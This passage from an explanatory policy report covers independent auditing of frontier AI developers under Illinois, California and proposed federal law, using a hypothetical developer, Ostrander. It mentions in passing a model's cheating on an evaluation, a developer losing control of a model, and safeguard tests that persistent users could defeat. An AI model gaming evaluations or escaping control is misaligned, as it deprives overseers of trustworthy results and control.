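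To register, auditors mostly just file information, including their qualifications and a written operating procedure. SB 813 adds a voluntary upper tier of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which must show the agency that they know how to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. Once designated, an IVO must report each year on its methods, governance and any funding that bears on its independence. Companies have some reason to use an IVO, because a court may consider the audit if someone sues over harm.

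Nine days after the signing, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought several deadlines forward. The agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the register by 1 December 2027. The order also requested advice on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large developers.

That advice came in a November report that the agency prepared with four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on legal and regulatory design for AI (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The report recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would address the conflict of interest more directly than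 any current rule. These recommendations are not binding (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and legislators could not introduce bills before 7 December.

For now, California has stricter auditor independence rules than Illinois but, unlike Illinois, it does not require frontier audits. A firm that California had removed from its register could probably still sign an Illinois audit, since AB 1405 appears to cover only audits under California law.

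Virginia may follow. Its legislature has told a state commission to study the licensing of IVOs, and a bill could come in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### A federal license and how to lose it

To get an IVO license under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an applicant would submit a plan to the Commerce Department covering the applicant's methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. The department would then have to find that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry.

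Choosing an independent auditor is difficult because the developer would still hire the independent verification organization (IVO). An organization whose whole income came from a handful of AI companies could hardly be called independent of the industry. The bill leaves this problem to later regulations on conflicts of interest and funding.

The department would have to revoke a license if it found any of the following:

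- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
- Technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has broken its other duties under the bill.

An IVO could lose its license for approving a model that proved inadequately protected, but it would have a defense if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This defense gives the IVO a good reason to record every weakness it notices, which helps offset its wish to please the client. It may also lead to long lists of minor recommendations in which a serious one is easy to miss.

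The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small nonprofit could hardly risk taking the work, but under the bill a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its license.

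| Auditor | Who chooses it | What disqualifies it | Official approval | Removal by an official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance auditor | The developer | Financial interest either way; pay tied to results | None | No procedure in the audit rules |
| California registered auditor (AB 1405) | The company, if it wants an audit | Interests that impair objectivity; own earlier work; recent responsibility at the company, for individual staff | Registration, compulsory from 2029 | Removal from the register |
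| California IVO (SB 813) | The company, if it wants an audit | The AB 1405 rules, plus criteria due by May 2027 | Designation | Suspension or termination |
| FRONTIER Act compliance auditor (proposed) | The developer | Same as Illinois | None | No procedure in the audit rules |
| FRONTIER Act IVO (proposed) | The very large developer | Lack of independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | License | Revocation |

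### The Gujarat experiment

All five arrangements let the company choose its auditor. The best-known test of an alternative is a two-year field experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there had been choosing and paying the private auditors who measured their emissions.

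The researchers divided the factories at random into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory could not bargain over it.
3. Other technicians went back to a sample of the factories and repeated the measurements.
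4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully and passed far fewer factories that exceeded the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution, which is the most important result for regulators because it means that honest reporting changed the factories' behavior as well as their records.

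Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the difference cannot be explained by cleaner factories having picked more honest auditors. But the researchers changed several things together, so we cannot tell from the overall result how much was due to the central pool and how much to the repeat measurements. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part would not know whether it would work on its own.

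**The central pool** would be the easiest to apply to AI. Each developer would pay a levy to the state, and the state would pay the auditor. This would work regardless of the number of developers. California's panel has proposed funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. A state that tracked those fees closely enough to tax them could probably also collect them and pay the auditors. If auditors could use CalCompute, they might also need fewer free credits from the companies they investigate.

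**Random assignment** is harder with so few qualified firms. Suppose that five could audit Ostrander, but two have advised it and another employs its former head of safety. Drawing between the remaining two would still be better than letting Ostrander choose, but one more conflict would leave only one eligible firm. Within a few years, each firm would also have had inside access to most of the leading developers, which would make those developers nervous about their trade secrets.

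Repeat measurements would work for some parts of an AI audit. Just as a technician can take a second reading from the same chimney, a second audit team can check when Ostrander's committee met and who approved the release. But two competent assessors might honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, as they could have over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with the second team, they might learn to give whatever answer they expected from that team.

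Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The bill does not require a random sample of these checks. It would be better if it did, because an auditor who knows that any assessment might be rechecked has a reason to be careful with all of them.

### Who checks the auditors

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, compares AI auditors with the big accounting firms, which risk their reputations each time they sign off on a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had approved the books of the energy company Enron. The example can also be read as evidence that reputational risk doesn't always prevent bad audits, since Andersen approved Enron's books despite having an enormous reputation to lose.

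In 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of public companies and can discipline them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good the audits are.

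Neither the Illinois audit rules nor AB 1405, as Mondaq describes it, sets up routine inspections. California's agency can investigate a violation only after someone notices and alleges it. In a market with four or five audit firms, revoking one firm's license could leave several developers without an auditor, so a regulator would probably also need milder sanctions, such as barring one partner or making the firm repeat an audit at its own expense.

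Giving the government more control over auditors creates a different kind of dependence. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at a federal AI safety center, who belong to an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), described concerns about the center's independence. The FRONTIER Act would put the licensing of IVOs in the same department, under an official whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. An administration that wanted a particular model released could pressure the IVO whose license it controlled.

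*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims no longer rest on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. Choosing auditors at random from an approved list would also help, because a random draw is harder to influence than an official's decision, though someone would still have to decide who gets on the list.

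### Who could do the work by 2028

A common objection to all these laws is that they rely on a profession that does not exist, which is largely true in 2026. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for working with outside assessors "nascent", and a company cannot hire a frontier AI auditor as easily as it would hire an accountant.

The number of people needed may be smaller than the objection suggests, though. Suppose that ten developers need an audit in 2028 and that each audit takes six people four months, which is the size of Apollo's current assignment at OpenAI. That comes to 240 months of work, or 20 people employed full-time for a year. Even if the true figure were three times as high, only 60 people would be needed. The main difficulty is finding people who understand frontier models, know how to conduct an audit and have no ties to the company they audit.

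Specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, know the models best, but they already work with the developers. If METR had just assessed OpenAI's monitoring, a ban on reviewing one's own work would keep it from auditing the same monitoring the following year. ITPro reports that OpenAI has described its current agreements as only a first phase, so the voluntary programs may make more of the best candidates unavailable just before the compulsory audits begin.

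Accounting and consulting firms have the opposite strengths. They know how to sample records, document findings and manage conflicts of interest, and they have plenty of staff. But few of those staff have worked with frontier models, and the firms are more likely to have other business with the developers. AB 1405 makes it easier for them to enter the market by treating licensed accountants as meeting some of its independence and reporting requirements. Companies that test and certify products could also enter, including UL Solutions, which employs a co-author of the Brundage paper.

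The most plausible auditor in 2028 is therefore an accounting firm leading a team of contracted specialists. Illinois allows this, and the FRONTIER Act would let an IVO use subcontractors as long as they met the same conflict-of-interest rules and the IVO stayed responsible for the whole assessment.

Illinois developers have only about a year and a half between the signing of the Act and the start of the audit duty, which makes no exception for a shortage of auditors. California's register is due to open just a month before the duty begins. The FRONTIER Act handles the problem better for its adequacy assessments, though its compliance audit has no similar safeguard. No developer would need an adequacy assessment until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed the first IVO with room for a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number, capacity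 and independence of IVOs.

Supporters reply that few people will train for a profession until someone has to hire them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Several of them work for organizations that might win the new business, which is a reason to be slightly skeptical of their optimism. The reply is still fairly convincing for compliance audits, which consist largely of reading records and interviewing staff, but weaker for adequacy assessments, which need reliable ways to measure the worst risks. It seems sensible to begin with compliance audits, as Illinois has done, and let audit firms learn on those.

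### A checklist for judging an auditor's independence

A regulator, investor or journalist with an audit report in hand could ask:

- **Who chose the auditor?** A draw or an assignment by the state is better than the developer's choice.
- **How much of the auditor's income comes from this developer?** A firm that would lose a quarter of its revenue is in a weak position to deliver bad news.
- **What else passes between them?** Look for consulting work, joint businesses, investments and free computing credits.
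- **Can the developer drop the auditor after a bad report?** A fixed term of several years gives more protection than a yearly contract.
- **Who on the team used to work for the developer, and is anyone seeking a job there?** The law may cover only the former.
- **Is the auditor reviewing its own tests or advice?** If so, another firm should check that part.
- **Who supplied the technical expertise?** The specialists should have done the work, not just lent their names to the bid.
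- **Did the developer dismiss an earlier auditor?** If it did, find out what that auditor had reported.
- **Can the auditor send its findings to the regulator without the developer's approval?** If not, ask who could have changed them.
- **Has anyone repeated part of the audit?** A few rechecked files say more about an auditor's honesty than a page of assurances.

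## Carrying out the annual compliance audit

Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act governs what a developer's auditor may see, what the audit report must contain and who can read it. Nobody has carried out such an audit yet. The Illinois General Assembly left several key terms undefined, so the first few auditors will strongly influence how strict the process becomes.

### The Illinois procedure, step by step

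The duty to have an auditor starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company that first passed $500 million during 2028 would become large on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. The 90-day grace period does not apply to the company's framework, which it would need from 1 January.

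From 1 January 2028, the developer must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to follow a framework begins the same day, so an auditor hired that month would have almost nothing to examine. The first useful reports will probably appear in late 2028 or in 2029.

The audit covers compliance with section 10 only. That includes following the framework, reviewing it each year, publishing a report with each new model, sending the state summaries of risk from internal use and avoiding misleading statements. The audit doesn't cover the whistleblower protections, the yearly registration or section 15, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents. If Ostrander lost control of a model, someone was hurt and Ostrander told nobody, its auditor could still report substantial compliance with section 10. The auditor can partly examine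 how Ostrander handles such incidents, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. But if the framework doesn't mention the 72-hour reporting deadline, the auditor may have no reason to check whether Ostrander met it.

This gap may be an oversight, because Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits of incident reporting as well as risk assessment.

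The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards for sampling records and documenting findings, but Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. The auditor will therefore have to work out much of the technical side itself.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. But it may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and impose confidentiality. The Act mentions only "materials", whereas the U.S. House of Representatives bill would also give compliance auditors timely access to staff and systems. An Illinois auditor who wants to interview the head of safety would be wise to include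 that right in the contract.

A ban on copying could also cause problems after the audit, because an auditor who left without notes could hardly defend a disputed finding six months later. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for someone else to reproduce it. One solution is to keep the working papers in a locked room at the developer's office, where only the auditor can change them.

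The finished report must contain:

1. a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10
2. any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them and recommendations for complying better
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior people are responsible and whether they have real authority
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit
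5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among its staff
6. the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The sixth item deserves more attention than it will probably get, because readers can use it to tell whether the auditor examined decisions or only read policies. The signature makes a named person answerable for the findings. Brundage and colleagues cite research on financial auditing which found that results improved when lead auditors were required to sign.

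The developer does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations or hold back a model while it fixes a problem. Any pressure to do either has to come from the people who read the report.

### What the public and the attorney general can read

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. The Act does not specify who writes the summary. The developer could write it, though the ban on misleading statements about compliance would limit how favorably it could present the findings.

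The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

The attorney general's copy may contain the same redactions, because the audit provisions entitle her only to a redacted version when she asks for access to the report. Suppose Ostrander's auditor reported the early committee meeting. Ostrander could claim that its release schedule was a trade secret and black out the dates of the meeting and the test results. The attorney general would then learn that something had happened out of order, but not whether the gap was two hours or two months. She might obtain the full text by other legal means, and the legislature seems to have expected this, because it exempted unredacted audit reports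 in the state's possession from public-records requests. But she would first have to suspect that the missing text was worth pursuing.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the evidence should still be available when someone asks for it.

Under the federal bill, a developer that published a redacted audit report would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. For the separate adequacy assessments of very large developers, the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general could also challenge a redaction as too broad, and the department would have 30 days to rule on the challenge. Illinois could adopt either rule without making any more information public.

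### Checking one commitment

Ostrander's framework includes the promise "No release before safeguard tests are complete." The auditor cannot check this until someone has decided what counts as a release, which tests are meant and when they are complete. If a preview for ten customers is not a release, or if the tests are complete whenever the safety team stops testing, the promise hardly restricts the company.

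*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to assess a commitment in a safety framework. The reviewer can grade the commitment as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company or an outside firm can break the commitment down into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that the reviewer can check one at a time. Or the reviewer can rate the maturity of the whole process on a scale, which the paper suggests probably goes beyond a compliance review.

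Controls suit this example best. Ostrander could require a written test plan that fixes the number of attempts in advance, a release system that will not publish a model until the testers' report is on file, and minutes recording that the committee read the report. The auditor would then collect evidence from several places:

| What the auditor needs to establish | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
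| Which rule applied on the day of release | Every version of the framework, with internal approval dates |
| When the tests finished | The test plan, the testers' original report and direct confirmation from the testers |
| What the committee knew when it decided | Minutes, the papers sent to members and private interviews |
| When outsiders first got the model | Deployment logs, including previews and customized versions |
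| Whether the tested model was the released one | Version records for the model, its filters and its settings |
| Whether anyone objected | Messages and escalation requests from the weeks before release |

According to the paper, organization charts, board minutes and similar documents mostly show how a company intends to govern itself. On their own, they would give little assurance about what happened. If Ostrander's minutes record that the committee considered safeguards, the auditor still needs the testers' email and the deployment log to find out whether the committee considered the test results.

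Suppose Ostrander released four models during the year. The auditor finds that each model's test finished before its release and that the committee read every report, but that one set of minutes was filed 11 days late. This is **substantial compliance** because the late minutes do not defeat the purpose of the rule, though the auditor should still mention them.

Suppose the committee approved the fourth model on 3 March, customers received it on 4 March and the test results arrived on 5 March. This is a **material deviation**. The report must explain it, give the company's reasons and recommend a way to prevent it. If the reason was the sales team's promise to deliver the model to a customer on 4 March, a sensible recommendation would be to stop the team from promising dates before testing is over.

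In a third version, Ostrander provides a one-page statement that testing ended on 2 March, but refuses to show the testers' report or the deployment log because of security concerns. The auditor has **insufficient access** to reach a conclusion and should say so instead of accepting the statement. The Act has no separate category for this, but the auditor can explain it when describing the information reviewed. Section 10 also includes the right of access, so an unjustified refusal could itself be a material deviation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as existing auditing standards allow.

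The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", and counting errors is a poor way to judge either, because one early release of a dangerous model matters more than 20 late forms. A report could say that the developer has substantially complied overall and list a serious deviation several pages later, so a careful reader should start with the deviations.

With only four releases, the auditor can check them all. But a developer may also change its filters, settings and customized versions many times a year. If Ostrander made 40 such changes and skipped the tests for four of them, an auditor who checked 10 at random would have about a 30% chance of missing all four. Checking 20 would cut that chance to about 5%. Readers therefore learn very little from a report that mentions a sample without giving its size.

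### When the company follows a weak framework perfectly

Only an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the developer's promises were good enough. Suppose Ostrander's test plan requires its staff to make only ten attempts to get past the safeguard. If each attempt has a 6% chance of success, there is about a 54% chance (0.94^10) that all ten will fail. Ostrander could run this test before every release, file the results on time and earn a clean compliance report for a safeguard that any persistent user could defeat.

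The Illinois auditor can do a little about this. A framework that did not address one of the ten required topics would violate section 10. A materially misleading public claim that Ostrander's testing was rigorous might also violate it. But the auditor's recommendations concern how to comply better, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether ten attempts are enough.

A published review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an adequacy assessment can look like. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic published everything required without assessing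 whether the report supported its claim.

Companies can also keep their most ambitious commitments out of the document that the auditor checks. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is its compliance document for California's SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Keeping the two separate is reasonable, because a company that faced penalties for every ambitious goal would soon stop announcing them. But if Anthropic used only the compliance framework in Illinois, a departure from the voluntary policy would not count as a deviation from the framework. The auditor could raise it only if it made one of Anthropic's public statements misleading.

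The FRONTIER Act would address weak frameworks in two ways. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework within 180 days of enactment. For very large developers, the IVO would also assess adequacy, covering both released models and those the company uses internally.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment |
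|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with section 10? | Did it follow its framework? | Do its measures reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, staff and systems | Necessary unredacted materials, staff and systems |
| Who receives the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department together |
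| Can officials see the full text? | No right in the audit provisions | Yes, the Commerce Department | Yes, the Commerce Department and US attorney general |
| Required response to findings | None | None | Written plan within 14 days |

The IVO would have seven days after receiving the developer's plan to give a signed opinion on whether the planned fixes were adequate. The developer would have to include that opinion in its report to the department, due 30 days after it received the assessment. This would make it much harder for the developer to ignore a recommendation. The IVO would also have to describe any material limits on its access. If it found that inadequate protection posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend use of the model.

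An adequacy assessment is more useful than a compliance finding if the assessor is right. But competent assessors can disagree about adequacy, so a compliance finding is easier to defend in court.

### How much confidence a report deserves, and what it costs

Two auditors can both report substantial compliance after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state which of their four levels, called AI Assurance Levels or AALs, it reached. Applied to Ostrander's release, the levels would work roughly like this:

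| Level | Typical length | What the auditor could establish | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The documents say that testing came first, and basic tests of the model show no obvious failure | Any gap between the documents and what people did | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Records, interviews and repeated tests support the company's account | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
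| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The auditor followed the release decision as the company made it | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The account holds up even if the company is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it projected that AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment starting soon.

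Illinois does not require a particular level. An auditor who relied on written statements from managers would be close to AAL-1 and could easily miss the early committee meeting. A compliance audit compares what a company wrote with what it did, so AAL-2 seems like the right minimum for this part.

An auditor can also be right about everything it examined and still give a misleading impression of the company. It might study the flagship product and overlook a riskier version built for one customer, or find that the public interface is secure while the stored model weights are easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistaking one part of a company for the whole. The Illinois framework must apply to all of a large developer's frontier models, so the auditor should ask for a complete list before choosing a sample.

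The fee is unlikely to be a serious burden. Ostrander's audit would cost $2 million, about 0.3% of its $700 million revenue. Staff time may be a bigger burden, because engineers have to find records and sit through interviews while lawyers check what the company can disclose. Homewood and colleagues suggest naming one person to coordinate requests and running an internal review first. The review could lower the fee and help the company fix problems early, but it also gives the company a chance to tidy up its records, so the outside auditor should ask to see the internal review too.

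Security is a more serious objection. The paper cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor's laptop with notes about a developer's defenses would be an attractive target. Companies can log every file that a reviewer opens, give each reviewer only the documents needed for one task and keep the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. A compliance auditor also rarely needs the model weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. For example, the auditor can use logs and minutes to check when Ostrander released its model.

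Getting employees to speak freely is harder. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or believe that complaining will change nothing. After the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI, those fears would be understandable. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys, strong whistleblower protection and a clear explanation of what staff may disclose. An auditor who interviews only people chosen by management, with a company lawyer in the room, will probably hear the company's official account.

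The Big Four accounting firms have some relevant experience from outside AI, having carried out the independent compliance audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of certain online platforms and search engines. But Homewood and colleagues rate these firms' AI expertise as low, so one of them might confirm that Ostrander had run its ten attempts and not realize how little this proved.

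Voluntary audits of safety frameworks have a shorter history. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now describes outside review mainly in connection with the company's Risk Reports, which set out the overall danger from its models and its reasons for proceeding. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, version 3.0 requires outside review when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report. That is a very high bar, and such a review is closer to an adequacy assessment than to the audit that Illinois will require.

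Homewood and colleagues sort a company's options into minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. The Illinois rules go further than the paper's comprehensive approach on publication, because they require a redacted version of the full report, while the comprehensive approach has the company publish a summary and share details privately. But the rules match the minimalist approach on how a company must respond to the audit, because they let it release its next model without fixing anything. A more ambitious company would decide before the audit which failures would delay a release. If Ostrander waited until the auditor found a problem, it would have to decide with a launch date approaching.

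### Whether once a year is often enough

A yearly audit can establish what a developer did, even though the developer can change a model, its filters or its access to other software within weeks. If Ostrander released a model on 4 March before the test results arrived, an attorney general can still act on that in December. By then, however, Ostrander may no longer handle releases in the same way.

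The delay makes the audit a poor warning system. Suppose the early release happened on 4 March 2028. Ostrander hires its auditor in November, receives the report on 31 January 2029 and publishes it on the last permitted day, 2 March. The public learns of the early release almost a year later, when customers may already be using a newer model.

Frameworks change quickly too. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (3.0 to 3.4) between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If this had been the company's legal framework, a yearly auditor would have had to check each decision against the version in force when it was made. The Illinois rules make this harder by giving a developer 30 days to publish a material change. Ostrander could apparently drop its rule on safeguard tests on 2 March, release the model on 4 March and publish the change on 1 April. An auditor who looked only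 at the website would not know which rule had applied at release, so the evidence table starts with internal approval dates.

Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software should monitor settings and filters continuously and warn the auditor when they differ from the version it examined.

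The adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act come closer to this. The IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The Commerce Department could also order extra assessments after a critical safety incident. However, Ostrander would be too small for any of this to apply.

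More frequent audits use up scarce auditors and tire the staff who answer the auditors' questions, and companies will resist any review that might delay a launch. Homewood and colleagues recommend a yearly review even in their comprehensive approach. They also warn that employees may behave better around a scheduled review and relax afterwards. Tying a review to each release would make this habit useful, because people would be most careful when a mistake could do the most harm.

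The best arrangement for Illinois would probably be a full audit once a year and a short check at each major release. The check could cover a few facts, such as whether the tests had finished, whether the committee had read the results and whether the tested version was the one being released. With the controls already in place, an auditor could do this in a day or two. The Act does not require such a check, but a developer could promise one in its framework, and the yearly auditor would then have to find out whether it had kept the promise.

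## Signing a yearly certification of compliance

In a yearly certification, the developer describes its own conduct and a named executive signs the statement, unlike an audit report, which is written by an outsider. No enacted frontier AI law requires such a certification, so the evidence on how one would work comes from a vetoed California bill and from older rules for banks, insurers and listed companies.

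### Three documents that share a name

People use "certification" for three different documents, which differ most in what happens to the signer if the contents are false.

| Document | Who signs | What it claims | What the signer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's statement | An executive of the developer | The company complied | Prosecution, if the statute makes a false statement a crime; otherwise mainly her job, while the company pays any penalty |
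| Auditor's opinion | The lead auditor | The auditor examined the company and reached these findings | Reputation and future clients; a penalty only if a statute covers auditors |
| Government license or certificate | A public official | The holder meets the state's requirements | Usually nothing personal, though the holder can lose the license |

An Illinois auditor risks little by signing a false report. The main penalty section of the state's legislation applies only to large developers, so the auditor would pay nothing under it. The developer might sue for breach of contract, but would have little reason to if the report was flattering.

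A license provides the least evidence about conduct, because the official signs it before the work begins. If the Commerce Department licensed an IVO in January, the license would not show whether the IVO did a careful assessment in June.

Of the three, only the officer's statement comes from someone who could have changed what the company did. Ostrander's auditor can report that customers received a model on 4 March 2028, a day before the safeguard test results arrived, but the chief executive could have stopped the release.

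### SB 1047 from certification to statement

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to certify their compliance each year to the Frontier Model Division, a new office inside California's Department of Technology, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign. The analysis mentions perjury only for a separate document, in which a developer would declare before training that it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in a model. A model with that declaration would not have needed the yearly certification.

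By 16 April, developers would also have had to sign the yearly certification under penalty of perjury. That draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required the division to review the certifications, publish a summary of its findings and advise the attorney general on possible violations, and allowed it to charge a filing fee. The draft would also have set up optional three-year accreditation for outside firms that certified developers' use of best practices.

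On 15 August Wiener dropped both the perjury penalty and the division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that "certifications" had become "statements", which developers would send to the attorney general.

The enrolled bill, which is the text that both houses passed, kept the same signatory. The developer had to file its first statement within 30 days of putting a model into use and then file one every year while the model stayed in use. Each statement had to contain:

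- an assessment of the critical harms that the model could reasonably cause or enable
- an assessment of the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not be enough, even if everyone followed it
- a description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the tests that supported the statement and contact details for any outsiders she relied on.

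The last item was new since April and is probably the best idea in the clause. An officer who had read nothing would have had to say so or lie, and the attorney general could have called the outsiders the officer named.

Other parts of the final version were weaker. The California Legislature did not require the attorney general to review the statements or publish anything about them, so they might have gone unread until something went wrong. After the August changes, the bill's main civil penalty applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It would not have covered a false statement about a model that had done neither, although other state law on false filings still applied. Only one signature was required, so a chief executive could have left the signing to the chief technology officer.

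The officer would also have been certifying compliance with the whole section, including duties to take "reasonable care" against critical harm. The officer could look up whether Ostrander tested a model before releasing it, but whether the company took reasonable care is a legal conclusion that a jury might reject three years later. A certificate limited to the company's own framework would be much easier to sign honestly, though it would have the usual weakness that the framework might require very little.

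### The dispute over perjury

Opponents said that the perjury clause could send developers to prison for honest mistakes. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the claim that failing to foresee how someone might misuse a model could lead to prison. Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the opponents' claim a misreading, because a perjury conviction in California requires that a person willfully stated something she knew to be false.

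Wiener seems to have been right about the law, but the critics had identified a real problem in the drafts, which attached the same criminal threat to forecasts as to statements of fact. A yearly certification mostly concerns what the company has done, while the declaration before training concerned what a model that did not yet exist would be able to do. An engineer could sign that declaration in good faith and turn out to be badly wrong. Even if no court would convict her, she might not want to rely on a prosecutor's restraint. The April draft did protect a developer that made a good-faith error in the declaration, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied.

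TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that the statements required after the bill dropped its perjury clause did not carry the same legal weight. Brookings suggests the change might not have made much difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and rarely win when they do, and because the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official filings took the clause's place. That is fair as far as convictions go, but perjury is a crime committed by a person, whereas a large company can treat a civil penalty as a business expense. An executive would probably read a certification more carefully if she faced a small chance of prison than if her employer faced a larger chance of a fine.

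Jayapal's plan for federal AI charters has since revived the threat of perjury. It also revives the forecasting problem, because executives would have to certify safety as well as compliance.

### What the enacted laws use instead

Illinois relies mainly on a ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both honest and reasonable.

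The exception requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose Ostrander's chief executive tells a conference that the company "completed safeguard tests before every release" in 2028. She believes it, so she is acting in good faith. But she never asked anyone for the dates, and she could have learned by sending two emails that one release came a day before its tests were finished. A court could well find her statement honest but unreasonable. The exception therefore works a little like a duty for executives to check their claims before making them publicly.

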